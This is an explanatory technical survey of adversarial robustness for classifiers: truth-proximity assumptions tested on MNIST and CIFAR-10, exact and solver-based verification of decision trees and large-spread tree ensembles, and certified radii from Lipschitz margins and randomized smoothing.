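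The error-region test is also very demanding. Diochnos and colleagues prove that if inputs are uniformly random strings of 10,000 bits, and a classifier gets 1% of them wrong, an input is on average within about 117 bit flips of one the classifier gets wrong. Mahloujifar and colleagues extend such results to many other distributions in which most inputs lie close to any sufficiently large set of inputs. These theorems may not apply to photographs. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured image classes at several resolutions and found that each occupies a much smaller part of the input space than such theories typically assume. They still found that attacks became easier as resolution increased, but they do not establish why.

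Another option is to build truth proximity into the attacker model. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) counts a change as adversarial only if it preserves the true label. If A(x) contains only such changes, the corrupted-instance and error-region tests give the same result, and a perfect classifier is robust everywhere. But whoever defines A(x) then has to know which changes preserve the true label. Knowing this is plausible when the change adds unused imports to malware, but much harder when it alters pixels.

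### Images that change class while the prediction stays the same

For images, truth proximity means that no change within the limit should alter what people see. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) introduced the idea of attacking a classifier by breaking this assumption. Such an attack changes the input's true class, but the classifier is too invariant and keeps its original prediction. Ordinary attacks instead exploit excessive sensitivity, making the prediction change when the true class has not.

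Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) note in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that a classifier that gives every input the same label is immune to attacks that try to change its prediction, but completely exposed to attacks that change the correct label while the prediction stays the same. A less extreme example is a digit classifier that first turns every pixel either black or white. This step removes most small changes to the pixels, which makes the classifier very stable. But it can also make images that people see as a 1 and a 4 identical, so the classifier must give both the same label.

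They also analysed a classifier for an existing artificial problem, telling points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3. The classifier ignores 10 of the 500 features. It is almost perfect on ordinary test points, but an attacker can exploit the ignored features in two ways. The attacker can move a point along the outer sphere until the classifier mistakes it for an inner one, or move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction. Each attack works only on points that start on one of the spheres, so a developer who tried only one attack would miss the classifier's weakness on the other sphere.

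In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested truth proximity on MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched the training set for the closest image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and changed the test digit to resemble it. The program made one set of altered digits aimed at a limit on L0 distance and one for each of two L∞ limits, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand.

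Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. They all agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered ones. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who labelled the image agreed on a digit other than the original.

| Change | Successful, by program | Successful, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ up to 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L∞ up to 0.4 | 37% | 88% |
| L0, about 26 pixels on average | 55% | not reported |

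The result for 0.3 is surprising because MNIST training images with different labels are far enough apart for a classifier to be robust on all of them at that limit. But the digits in MNIST are centred and straightened. People can also recognise many digits that MNIST lacks, and some of these are within 0.3 of a digit with a different label.

Tramèr and colleagues then examined a network with a certificate from earlier work. For 87% of the MNIST test images, the certificate guarantees that the network predicts the original label after any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 images that the program had altered within this limit, the network's predictions matched the original labels 96% of the time but the human labels only 63% of the time. On the 50 images altered by hand, they matched the human labels 12% of the time, about as often as random guesses among ten digits.

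The certificate is mathematically valid because it concerns the original labels. It guarantees robustness in the corrupted-instance sense, which means the network must misclassify these images.

Among the images whose human label had changed under the 0.4 limit, an undefended network agreed with people on 51%, while Binary-ABS, a defence with 60% accuracy under ordinary attacks of that size, agreed with them on 8%. These percentages come from a few dozen images at most, but the pattern was consistent. In a series of networks, the larger the changes a network was trained against, the less it agreed with people. Even a network trained with a limit of 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on changes of 0.3 or more.

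Choosing a better limit can't fully solve the problem, because distances match human perception poorly. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, which changed the image by an L2 distance of 19. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible. A limit of 19 would require the classifier to keep the label "goldfinch" for the pineapple image, while a smaller limit would allow imperceptible noise to change the label.

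A distance that always put images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would avoid this problem. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a distance is as hard as solving the classification problem, because a classifier could use it to copy the label of the nearest known example. Training on rotated and shifted digits helped somewhat, because it teaches the network which changes are harmless. Networks trained in this way against large changes still matched human labels less often than an undefended network did.

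The changes allowed on MNIST are unusually large, whereas the standard limit for CIFAR-10 is only 8/255, or about 0.03. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, checked whether truth proximity holds on CIFAR-10. Their best network classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test images correctly under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 altered images that the network had misclassified. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence.

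By this rule, 727 of the images were invalid. For 39% of these, most of the people made the same prediction as the network, which differed from the original label, because the altered image clearly showed a different class. The corrupted-instance test therefore counted the network's predictions as errors even though they matched those of most people. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the invalid images, the network's accuracy under attack rose to 79.49%. They estimate that people would score about 90% on the full set of altered images, assuming that people correctly classify every image that the network does.

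These figures are rough because only three people, all from the research team, labelled the images. The attack also targeted a network trained to resist attacks, and earlier work had found that altered images made from such networks fool people more often. But if the estimate is approximately right, truth proximity fails on several percent of images at the limit that most CIFAR-10 results use. That is enough to affect comparisons between the best defences, which often differ by one or two percentage points. Most of the network's failures, however, were on images that people could still label.

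### What different papers call these properties

Papers can use the same term for different tests. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes an adversarial example as an input that leads to an incorrect prediction, but its formula requires only that the prediction change. *SDM* (2026) uses the term for an input whose prediction differs from the original true label. Wang, Webb and Rainforth observe that researchers usually define robustness at a single input by whether the prediction changes, but define accuracy under attack by whether it matches the original true label. A paper can therefore use "robust" to mean stable in its theorems and both stable and correct in its results.

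The formula identifies the property more reliably than the name does. If the formula compares the prediction on the altered input with g(x), the property is stability, and if it compares that prediction with y, the property is robustness.

| Source | Name for stability | Name for robustness (stable and correct) | Name for matching the truth on every altered input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calzavara and colleagues | stability | robustness | |
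| Diochnos and colleagues | prediction-change robustness | corrupted-instance robustness | error-region robustness |
| Gourdeau and colleagues | | constant in the ball | exact in the ball |
| Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri | robustness | astuteness | |
| Izza and Marques-Silva | robustness | | |
| Hu and colleagues | local robustness | certified robust accuracy, if proved | |
| Ranzato and colleagues | individual fairness | | |
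| Tramèr and colleagues | | low robust error | no adversarial examples in the broadest sense |
| *Random Logit Scaling* | no adversarial examples | | |
| *SDM* | | no adversarial examples | |

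## Proving stability and robustness for decision trees and tree ensembles

Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on the robustness rate and can be far above it. Decision trees show this clearly because their robustness can be checked exactly, and checking a single tree takes little computation.

### When a failed attack means little

Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, attacked tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many decision trees. They trained some of these ensembles with XGBoost, a library whose models add up a score from each tree. Of the four datasets, one described phishing web addresses and three described network traffic. The attacker could change every feature by up to 0.3 standard deviations. The last three columns give XGBoost's accuracy under each attack, averaged over ten attack sizes from zero to that limit.

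| Dataset | Accuracy without an attack | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 98.1% | 98.0% | 65.3% | 36.2% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 97.4% | 88.6% | 80.6% | 29.9% |
| NF-ToN-IoT | 99.8% | 97.3% | 51.6% | 46.0% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 89.4% | 43.8% |

Testing with ZOO alone would have made the phishing detector look almost perfectly robust. ZOO changes each feature by a tiny amount, measures how the classifier's score changes, and moves in the direction that seems most damaging. But a tree's output is constant within each leaf, so a tiny change normally has no effect. In the two-feature example tree, changing either feature of (8,6) by 0.0001 leaves the prediction at −1. ZOO would find no direction to follow, even though lowering x₂ by 1 is a successful attack.

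Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that bring the classifier closer to an error, so it doesn't need a slope. On the phishing data, it evaluated the model 150 times per instance at each attack size, compared with about 980 times for ZOO. Giving ZOO ten times as many steps didn't lower XGBoost's score on that data. When Rajhans and Khawarev repeated the experiments with five random seeds, the average gap between the two attacks was 53 to 58 percentage points on every dataset.

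On UNSW-NB15, a random forest (an ensemble whose trees each learn from a random sample of the data) kept an average accuracy of 81% under ZOO and 84% under HopSkipJump, but only 18% under Square Attack. Even the Square Attack figures are upper limits on accuracy under the strongest possible attack, and there is no reliable rule for choosing the right attack in advance.

Even testing a huge number of inputs can miss violations. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, studied an XGBoost model that predicts where the ground will slide sideways in an earthquake. One rule was that the model should never predict sliding at sites more than 2.5 km from a free face, such as a riverbank, if the shaking is weaker than 0.35 g. Kumar tested 1.6 billion evenly spaced inputs, 32.6 million of which met the rule's conditions, and found no violation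 in 184 seconds. A solver that analyses the model's formula found one in 0.19 seconds. The violations lay between 2.500 and 2.505 km, whereas neighbouring test points were about 0.017 km apart. This rule concerns physics rather than evasion, but a test for evasion attacks can miss a narrow region in the same way.

A verifier tries to prove that a property holds on an instance against every manipulation in A(x). A sound verifier never certifies an instance that lacks the property, so the share of instances it certifies is a lower bound on the share that have the property. A complete verifier certifies every instance that has the property. A verifier that is both sound and complete gives the exact share if it finishes on every instance. If it runs out of time on some, counting those as failures gives a lower bound, and counting them as successes gives an upper bound.

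### Checking one tree leaf by leaf

A(x) usually contains infinitely many inputs, but a tree has only finitely many leaves, and all inputs that reach the same leaf get the same prediction. To check a tree on x, it is enough to find out which leaves the attacker can reach. The 2023 paper by Calzavara and colleagues describes the procedure for attackers with a distance limit:

1. Attach to each leaf the box of inputs that reach it. The box starts as the whole feature space, and each test on the way to the leaf cuts it at a threshold.
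2. For each leaf, compute the smallest change that moves x into its box. This can be done one feature at a time. A feature whose value already lies in the box's range needs no change, and any other feature moves to the nearest end of the range.
3. List the leaves whose smallest change is within the attacker's power.

The tree is stable on x if all the listed leaves have the same label, and robust if that label is y. The example tree has four leaves:

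| Box | Prediction | Smallest change from (12,7) | Smallest change from (8,6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≤ 10, x₂ ≤ 5 | +1 | lower both by 2 | lower x₂ by 1 |
| x₁ ≤ 10, x₂ > 5 | −1 | lower x₁ by 2 | none |
| x₁ > 10, x₂ ≤ 8 | +1 | none | raise x₁ by just over 2 |
| x₁ > 10, x₂ > 8 | −1 | raise x₂ by just over 1 | raise both by just over 2 |

The usual attacker, who can change one feature by at most 1, can reach only the third leaf from (12,7) but can reach the first two leaves from (8,6). This confirms the earlier results that the tree is robust on (12,7) and unstable on (8,6).

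The same table also works for other attackers. From (12,7), the smallest change that gives a prediction of −1 is raising x₂ by just over 1. The tree is therefore stable there for any L1, L2 or L∞ limit up to and including 1. An L0 attacker who may change one feature by any amount can reach either −1 leaf, so the tree is unstable against that attacker.

The procedure is sound and complete because every input in A(x) falls into a listed leaf, and every listed leaf contains an input that the attacker can produce. For a tree with n nodes and d features, it takes O(nd) time because it computes a box with d sides for each node. But moving from a node to its child changes only one side of the box, so Calzavara and colleagues reduce the time to O(n) by keeping a single box and updating only that feature's contribution to the distance.

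### Attacks on different trees can conflict

Many ensembles predict by majority vote. Checking each tree separately and counting how many the attacker can fool may give too pessimistic an answer. Calzavara and colleagues give an example with three trees and an instance with true label +1 and first feature x₁ = 11. The attacker can change x₁ by up to 2, to any value from 9 to 13. The trees split on x₁ at 10, 12 and 17, and all three vote +1 on the original instance.

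| Value of x₁ | Tree with threshold 10 | Tree with threshold 12 | Tree with threshold 17 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 10 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Above 10, up to 12 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Above 12, up to 13 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |

The attacker can fool the first tree by lowering x₁ and the second by raising it, but can't do both at once. At least two trees always vote +1, so the ensemble is robust even though two of its three trees are not. A verifier that only counted vulnerable trees would be sound, but it could not certify this instance.

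An exact verifier must therefore determine which attacks on individual trees are compatible. An ensemble of 101 trees with 64 leaves each has 64¹⁰¹, or about 10¹⁸², ways to choose one leaf from each tree. Most of these combinations are impossible because the leaves' boxes don't overlap, but ruling them out can take a very long time.

Calzavara and colleagues cite a 2016 proof by Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph that deciding whether an attack on a tree ensemble exists is NP-complete for attackers with a distance limit. A proposed attack is easy to check, but no known algorithm can find one or rule one out in polynomial time for every ensemble. Later work largely extended this result to ensembles whose trees contain only one test each.

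### Solvers and Silva

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and exact solvers handle many real ensembles. One approach is to write each tree as a nested if-then-else formula, add up the scores, and use a solver to check whether any allowed input gives the wrong result. In a simplified example from Kumar, sites with groundwater deeper than 5 m must have a total score of at most 0. At such depths, the first tree gives −0.1 or 0.05 and the second gives 0.2 or −0.3. The solver finds that 0.05 and 0.2 can occur together, and their total of 0.25 violates the rule. If no possible combination violates it, the solver has proved that the rule holds. For robustness, the allowed inputs would be those in A(x), and a violation would be a score on the wrong side of the decision threshold.

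Such a proof applies to the formula, so the formula has to match the model. XGBoost rounds numbers to 32 bits, while the solver uses exact arithmetic. XGBoost also stores a constant part of the score separately from the trees. Kumar had to reproduce the rounding, include the constant, and run each counterexample through the actual model to check that the outputs agreed.

Verification time rises quickly with the size of the ensemble. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, used a mixed-integer linear programming solver to verify random forests with 5 to 125 trees and depths of 3 to 9. The time grew with both the number of trees and their depth, either exponentially or as a power law with a large exponent. Using a tenth as many trees made verification 10 to over 1,000 times faster.

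The adversarial accuracy that Gerlach and colleagues define is the stability rate, but they compute the attack success rate as 1 − (adversarial accuracy / ordinary accuracy), which makes sense only if adversarial accuracy is the robustness rate. Under their definition, a constant classifier with 50% accuracy has an adversarial accuracy of 1, because its prediction never changes, so its attack success rate is 1 − 1/0.5, or −100%.

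Newer methods handle larger ensembles. Kumar cites a 2026 method by Varshney and colleagues that analyses the sensitivity of ensembles with up to 800 trees. *CERBO* (2026) applies a certifier for boosted trees to a different problem, proving that particular actions would change the outcome for rejected people.

Silva, a verifier by Ranzato and Zanella, uses abstract interpretation, a technique for analysing ordinary computer programs. The analysis tracks a simple description of many inputs at once instead of running the program on each input. The 2020 paper by Calzavara and colleagues uses the signs of numbers as an example. The sum of two positive numbers is positive, but the sum of a positive and a negative number could have any sign, so the analysis must allow for every possibility. Such an analysis never misses an attack, but it may report one that doesn't exist.

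Silva describes inputs with boxes. Under L∞, A(x) is a box, so this description is exact. Under L1 or L2, a box around A(x) also contains corners that the attacker can't reach. For example, the tree classifies (9.4, 8.6) as −1. An L1 attacker with a limit of 1 can't change this, because a +1 requires raising x₁ by just over 0.6 and lowering x₂ by 0.6, which together exceed the limit. But the surrounding box contains (10.4, 7.6), which the tree classifies as +1, so an analysis of the whole box would wrongly report an attack.

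False alarms can be rare in practice. Calzavara and colleagues used abstract interpretation to check single trees against the attacker with rules and a budget. On cases small enough to check exactly, their estimate of the error rate under attack was at most 2 percentage points too high. For large ensembles, time and memory are the bigger problem. An exact analysis must split a box whenever it straddles a threshold, and the number of pieces can multiply with each tree.

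### Keeping thresholds apart

Some properties can be proved for an ensemble by checking one tree at a time. If no tree's score falls when a feature rises, the total score can't fall either. Kumar used this to prove such a property for 100 trees in 0.6 seconds, while a direct proof for the whole ensemble took 480 seconds. Robustness doesn't generally split into separate checks for each tree, because attacks on different trees can conflict.

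The 2023 paper by Calzavara and colleagues avoids the conflicts by restricting the ensemble. An ensemble is large-spread for an attacker with limit k if any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than 2k apart. In the three-tree example, k is 2, so the thresholds must be more than 4 apart. The thresholds 12 and 17 are far enough apart, but 10 and 12 are not.

The attacker can move a feature anywhere from x₁ − k to x₁ + k, so if two thresholds are more than 2k apart, the attacker can't cross both from the same instance. For example, with k = 2 and thresholds at 12 and 17, an attacker who starts at x₁ = 14 can cross only the first, and one who starts at 16 can cross only the second. An attacker who starts at 15 can reach values from 13 to 17 and can't cross either threshold, because 17 still passes the test x₁ ≤ 17.

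The smallest attacks on different trees must therefore change different features, so the attacker can combine them without one undoing another. The size of the combined attack is the sum of the separate sizes under L0 and L1, the square root of the sum of their squares under L2, and the largest of them under L∞.

To check a large-spread ensemble with an odd number of trees, m, on an instance that it classifies correctly:

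1. For each tree, find the smallest change that makes it vote for the wrong class. This change is zero if the tree already does so.
2. If the attacker can fool fewer than (m + 1)/2 trees, the ensemble is robust.
3. Otherwise, take the (m + 1)/2 cheapest attacks and compute their combined size. The ensemble is robust if this exceeds k.

Suppose that an attacker can fool four of an ensemble's five trees with changes of size 0.5, 1, 1.2 and 2, and that k is 2.5. The attacker needs three wrong votes. Under L1, the three smallest changes add up to 2.7, which exceeds k, so the ensemble is robust even though the attacker could fool any of the four trees alone. Under L∞, the combined size is that of the largest of the three changes, 1.2, so the attack succeeds.

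The check takes O(N + m log m) time, where N is the total number of nodes. The N term comes from visiting every node, and the m log m term comes from sorting the attacks by size. Replacing the true label with the ensemble's own prediction turns the check into one for stability.

### The cost in accuracy

Ordinary training doesn't produce large-spread ensembles. In the forests that Calzavara and colleagues trained, any two trees violated the condition, because trees tend to reuse the most informative features with similar thresholds. Their training method starts with a random forest that has more trees than needed and adds trees from it to the final ensemble one at a time, preferring those that conflict on the fewest features. It pushes conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts and discards a tree if conflicts remain after a set number of attempts.

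They tested the method on two image datasets, each reduced to two classes, and on malware and web spam. The table shows the results for ensembles of 101 trees at the largest L∞ limit they tried. Silva verified the ordinary forests with a time limit of one second per instance, and the ranges reflect instances on which it timed out.

| Dataset | Limit | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robustness rate, ordinary | Robustness rate, large-spread |
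|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, T-shirts and dresses | 0.015 | 96% | 92% | 50–52% | 89% |
| MNIST, digits 2 and 6 | 0.015 | 99% | 99% | 62–72% | 94% |
| REWEMA, malware | 0.015 | 98% | 88% | 78% | 88% |
| Webspam | 0.0006 | 94% | 85% | 81% | 82% |

On MNIST, robustness improved a lot with no loss of accuracy. On Webspam, the large-spread ensemble lost 9 points of accuracy and gained 1 point of robustness, so its main advantage is that it is easy to verify. About 70% of the Webspam instances belong to one class, so a classifier that always predicts that class would already be robust on about 70% of them. The trade-off was better at smaller limits. With a limit of 0.0002, the ensemble lost 3 points of accuracy and gained 2 of robustness.

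On the malware data, the large-spread ensemble's accuracy and robustness rate are both 88%, so practically all its correct predictions are stable against this attacker. Calzavara and colleagues found that the ensemble relied more on categorical features, whose values are far apart. A change of 0.015 can't turn a 0 into a 1, so the certificate doesn't cover a malware author who does this by adding an import to a program.

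Verifying the large-spread ensemble was much faster than verifying the ordinary forest. For the MNIST ensembles in the table, the large-spread check took 129 seconds and used 0.03 GB of memory for the whole test set of about 4,200 images. Silva, with up to 60 seconds per image, took 14,448 seconds and used 64 GB on the ordinary forest, and left 190 images undecided. With 10 minutes per image, it still left 166 undecided. The comparison shows the benefit of changing the model and the verifier together, since the two tools checked different models and the large-spread check can't be used on an ordinary forest.

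Training takes longer, especially for large ensembles and large limits. The slowest case, 101 trees on Webspam, took about half an hour. However, training happens only once, whereas verification has to be repeated for every instance.

### Boosted ensembles

In a boosted ensemble, such as one trained with XGBoost or LightGBM, each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The ensemble adds up the trees' scores and picks the class based on whether the total reaches a threshold. Calzavara and colleagues (2024) extend the large-spread method to these ensembles.

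With majority voting, each fooled tree changes exactly one vote, so the attacker should start with the attacks that need the smallest perturbations. When trees output scores, a small perturbation may barely change the score. In one example, a tree gives an instance with true label −1 a score of 0.2, and higher scores favour +1. Adding 1 to the first feature raises the score to 0.3, while adding 5 to the second raises it to 0.8. The better choice depends on the attacker's budget and on the attacks available against other trees.

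This problem does not arise under L∞, because changing one feature does not reduce how much the others can change. The attacker can therefore choose the most damaging reachable leaf in every tree. The verifier adds up the damage and checks whether it pushes the total across the threshold, which takes O(N) time.

Under L0, L1 and L2, the attacks share a budget, so choosing among them resembles the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit. Calzavara and colleagues prove that verification remains NP-hard for these attackers even if the ensemble is large-spread. Their algorithm goes through the trees one by one and records the most damage the attacker can do with each possible budget. This is fast when the budget is a small whole number, as it usually is under L0. Under L1 and L2, they round the attack sizes down and the budget up to whole numbers, which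 keeps the method sound but can cause false alarms.

They trained the ensembles with a modified version of LightGBM, which stops later trees from using thresholds too close to those in earlier trees. The table shows some results at the largest limit for each attacker. The results for the ordinary ensembles are again ranges because the verifier (either Silva or an exact solver) couldn't decide some instances in the time allowed, here 10 seconds each.

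| Dataset | Attacker | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robustness rate, ordinary | Robustness rate, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | L∞ up to 0.015 | 97% | 97% | 47–89% | 88% |
| Fashion-MNIST | L1 up to 0.15 | 97% | 96% | 72% | 66% |
| MNIST | L∞ up to 0.03 | 99% | 99% | 75–95% | 97% |
| MNIST | L0 up to 3 features | 99% | 99% | 23–65% | 96% |
| Webspam | L∞ up to 0.0008 | 99% | 99% | 61–97% | 96% |
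| Webspam | L0 up to 3 features | 99% | 96% | unknown | 79% |

Boosting recovered most of the lost accuracy, probably because later trees can compensate for the restrictions on earlier ones. It is often unclear whether the large-spread ensembles are more robust. On Webspam under L∞, the ordinary ensemble's rate could be anywhere from 61% to 97%, so it might be slightly higher than the large-spread ensemble's 96%. On Fashion-MNIST under L1, the large-spread ensemble was less robust. Calzavara and colleagues attribute such cases to the large-spread ensembles being noticeably smaller than the ordinary ones.

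Defending against the L0 attacker requires the strictest separation, because this attacker can change a feature by any amount. No two trees may use the same feature, which may explain why accuracy on Webspam, which has only 254 features, fell by 3 points under L0 but not under L∞.

Calzavara and colleagues also compared verification times on 500 instances, using ordinary and large-spread ensembles of the same size. At the largest L∞ limit, the time fell from 3,448 seconds with Silva to 4 seconds on Fashion-MNIST, and from 2,142 to 4 on Webspam. On MNIST, however, both tools took 3 seconds at the largest limit, and at the smallest limit Silva took 1 second while the other tool took 13. The researchers had no clear explanation for this, except that particular cases of an NP-hard problem can be easy.

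## What a certificate says when the true label is unknown

The inputs a classifier receives in use come without true labels. A mail server, for example, has to sort a message before anyone has read it. A verifier can then compare the predictions on altered versions of the input with g(x) but not with y. The certificate therefore proves only stability, and a wrong prediction can have a valid certificate. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certified neural networks, that certifying correctness would require the true label when the prediction is made, and that no current method comes close to this.

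### From labelled test instances to a new input

A labelled test set shows how often stable predictions are correct. In the eight-instance example, the tree is stable on six instances and correct on five of them. If a verifier certifies the tree's prediction on a new input, the natural estimate of the chance that the prediction is correct is 5/6, or 83%. For a prediction the verifier finds unstable, the estimate is only 1/2. A certificate can therefore be evidence, but not proof, that a prediction is correct. The same seems true of some real networks. Tao and colleagues' figures for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network imply that roughly 94% of the predictions that withstood tampering were correct, compared with 84% of all predictions.

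The rate of 5/6 applies to new inputs only if they come from the same source as the test set, in the same proportions. All three of the tree's stable +1 predictions are correct, but only two of its three stable −1 predictions are. If the tree receives a larger share of inputs that it labels −1, the rate is likely to fall. An attacker can also look for stable errors and send those.

The test set must also be large enough to estimate the true rate precisely. With 5 correct out of 6, a 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 36% to 99.6%. With 500 correct out of 600, it runs from about 80% to 86%.

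The verifier may also receive an input z that an attacker has already altered from x. If the attacker can reverse every change, as under a distance limit, then x belongs to A(z). A certificate for z then implies that g(x) = g(z), so the attack has not changed the prediction.

This reasoning fails for one-way changes. Suppose an attacker can only lower x₂, and by at most 1. The tree correctly labels (8,6) as −1, but the attacker changes it to (8,5), which the tree labels +1. Lowering x₂ further still gives +1, so the tree is stable on (8,5), and a verifier would certify the wrong label. The same problem arises when a malware author can only add imports, because a certificate for the received file covers further additions but not those already made. To rule out an earlier attack, the verifier would have to check every x that the attacker could have turned into z.

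### Dividing the margin by its rate of change

A neural network usually computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the gap between the two highest scores. If the margin is 2 and can't shrink by more than 4 per unit of distance from the input, the prediction can't change within a distance of 0.5.

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, turned this idea into a certificate for individual inputs. Let c be the predicted class and f_c(x) its score. For every other class j, let L_j be an upper bound on how fast f_c − f_j can change anywhere within a distance R of x. The prediction is then constant within a distance of

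min( R, smallest value over j of (f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / L_j ).

The formula contains the predicted class but not the true label. The radius can't exceed R because the bounds L_j apply only within that distance. Choosing R involves a compromise, since a smaller region usually allows a lower bound on the rate of change. Suppose the margin over the only other class is 2:

| R | Fastest change within R | Margin divided by this | Certified radius |
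|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 3.5 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

A linear classifier's score changes at the same rate everywhere, so the certificate is exact. For the one-feature classifier that Izza and Marques-Silva used, dividing the score at x = 0.7 (about 0.00504) by the slope (about 0.932) gives 0.0054, the true distance to the boundary.

For networks, the difficulty is finding a good bound. Hein and Andriushchenko derived theirs for networks with one hidden layer and noted that the computation grows rapidly with more layers. A cheaper approach uses one bound for the whole input space, called a Lipschitz constant. If L bounds how fast the whole list of scores can move, in L2 distance, the certified L2 radius is

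margin / (√2 × L).

The √2 appears because the shortest way to close a gap of m between two scores is to lower one by m/2 and raise the other by m/2, which moves the list of scores by m/√2.

Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives a valid L, but it is often far too large. Leino and colleagues obtained a bound of around ten million for an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network and about 16 for one trained with their method. Brau and colleagues point out that a large margin is not evidence of stability unless L is known and small. An ordinary network can have a very large margin on an image and lose it after a tiny change to that image.

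Hein and Andriushchenko objected to global bounds because an ideal robust classifier is nearly constant over large regions and changes sharply between them, so a global bound reflects only the sharp transitions. In their experiments, local bounds were up to eight times smaller than global ones. Leino and colleagues later proved that if local bounds certify a classifier on a finite set of points, some other classifier makes the same predictions on those points and can be certified on all of them with a global bound. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find such a classifier, but their results suggested that it often can. A global bound also makes certification fast, because it needs to be computed only once. They certified their network on the CIFAR-10 test set in 0.4 seconds.

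Work on local bounds continues. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025), for example, divides the margin by √2 times a bound that is valid only near the input.

### Randomized smoothing

Random noise is a poor test of a classifier's stability because it can miss nearly every successful attack, but it can be used to build a new classifier whose stability is provable. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) constructs a smoothed classifier g from any base classifier f. For an input x, g predicts the class that f is most likely to give when independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to each feature of x.

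Let p_A be the probability that f gives the most likely class and p_B the probability that it gives the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that g's prediction is constant within an L2 distance of

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so

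R = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64.

The radius of 0.64 comes from the worst case. With two classes, the base classifier that is easiest to attack has a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's change. If 90% of the noisy copies of x fall on the same side of this boundary as x, the boundary is 1.28σ, or 0.64, away from x. Moving x by 0.64 puts it on the boundary, where half of the noisy copies fall on each side and the vote is tied. Any other base classifier with the same probabilities is at least as hard to attack. No larger radius can be proved from the two probabilities alone.

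The exact probabilities are unknown for a neural network, so the method estimates them by sampling:

1. Classify a small number of noisy copies of x, such as 100, and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify a much larger number, n, of fresh noisy copies and count how often f gives the candidate class.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p_A that is wrong with probability at most α.
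4. If the bound exceeds 1/2, return the candidate class with the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

Cohen and colleagues used n = 100,000 and α = 0.001. If 90,000 of the copies get the candidate class, the lower bound is about 0.897 and the radius is 0.63 instead of 0.64. The procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius within which g's prediction changes. The certificate applies only to g, so f may still be easy to attack.

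The last step replaces p_B with its largest possible value, 1 − p_A. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that this loses information when there are many classes. For example, if p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.2, the full formula gives a radius of 0.18 for σ = 0.5, but the simplified procedure abstains because 0.45 is below 1/2.

Smoothing works with any base classifier, however large, because the proof requires no assumptions about it. Its main disadvantage is that certification is slow. In 2019, certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet.

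### The largest radius goes to a constant classifier

Neither method uses the true label, so a constant classifier does as well as possible on both. With constant scores, the margin never changes, and the first method certifies a prediction at any distance. Smoothing a constant base classifier produces the same class for all n noisy copies. The lower bound on p_A is then α^(1/n), and the radius is

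R = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the largest radius the procedure can return for any classifier is about 3.8σ, or 1.9 for σ = 0.5. A constant classifier gets this radius on every input. Its true radius is infinite, but no finite sample can prove that. A developer who ranked smoothed classifiers by average certified radius on unlabelled inputs would therefore put a constant classifier first.

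Certified accuracy takes the true label into account. Cohen and colleagues define it at radius r as the share of test instances that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. It is a lower bound on the robustness rate for an attacker with an L2 limit just below r. With smoothing, there is a small chance that the bound is wrong because of sampling error. A constant classifier's certified accuracy is the share of test instances that belong to the class it always predicts, which is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet.

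Certified accuracy depends on the radius, so researchers often publish it as a curve over a range of radii. To compare curves, many have used the average certified radius, which is the mean certified radius over the test set, with misclassified instances counted as zero. This metric depends on the true labels, but one very large radius can make up for several errors.

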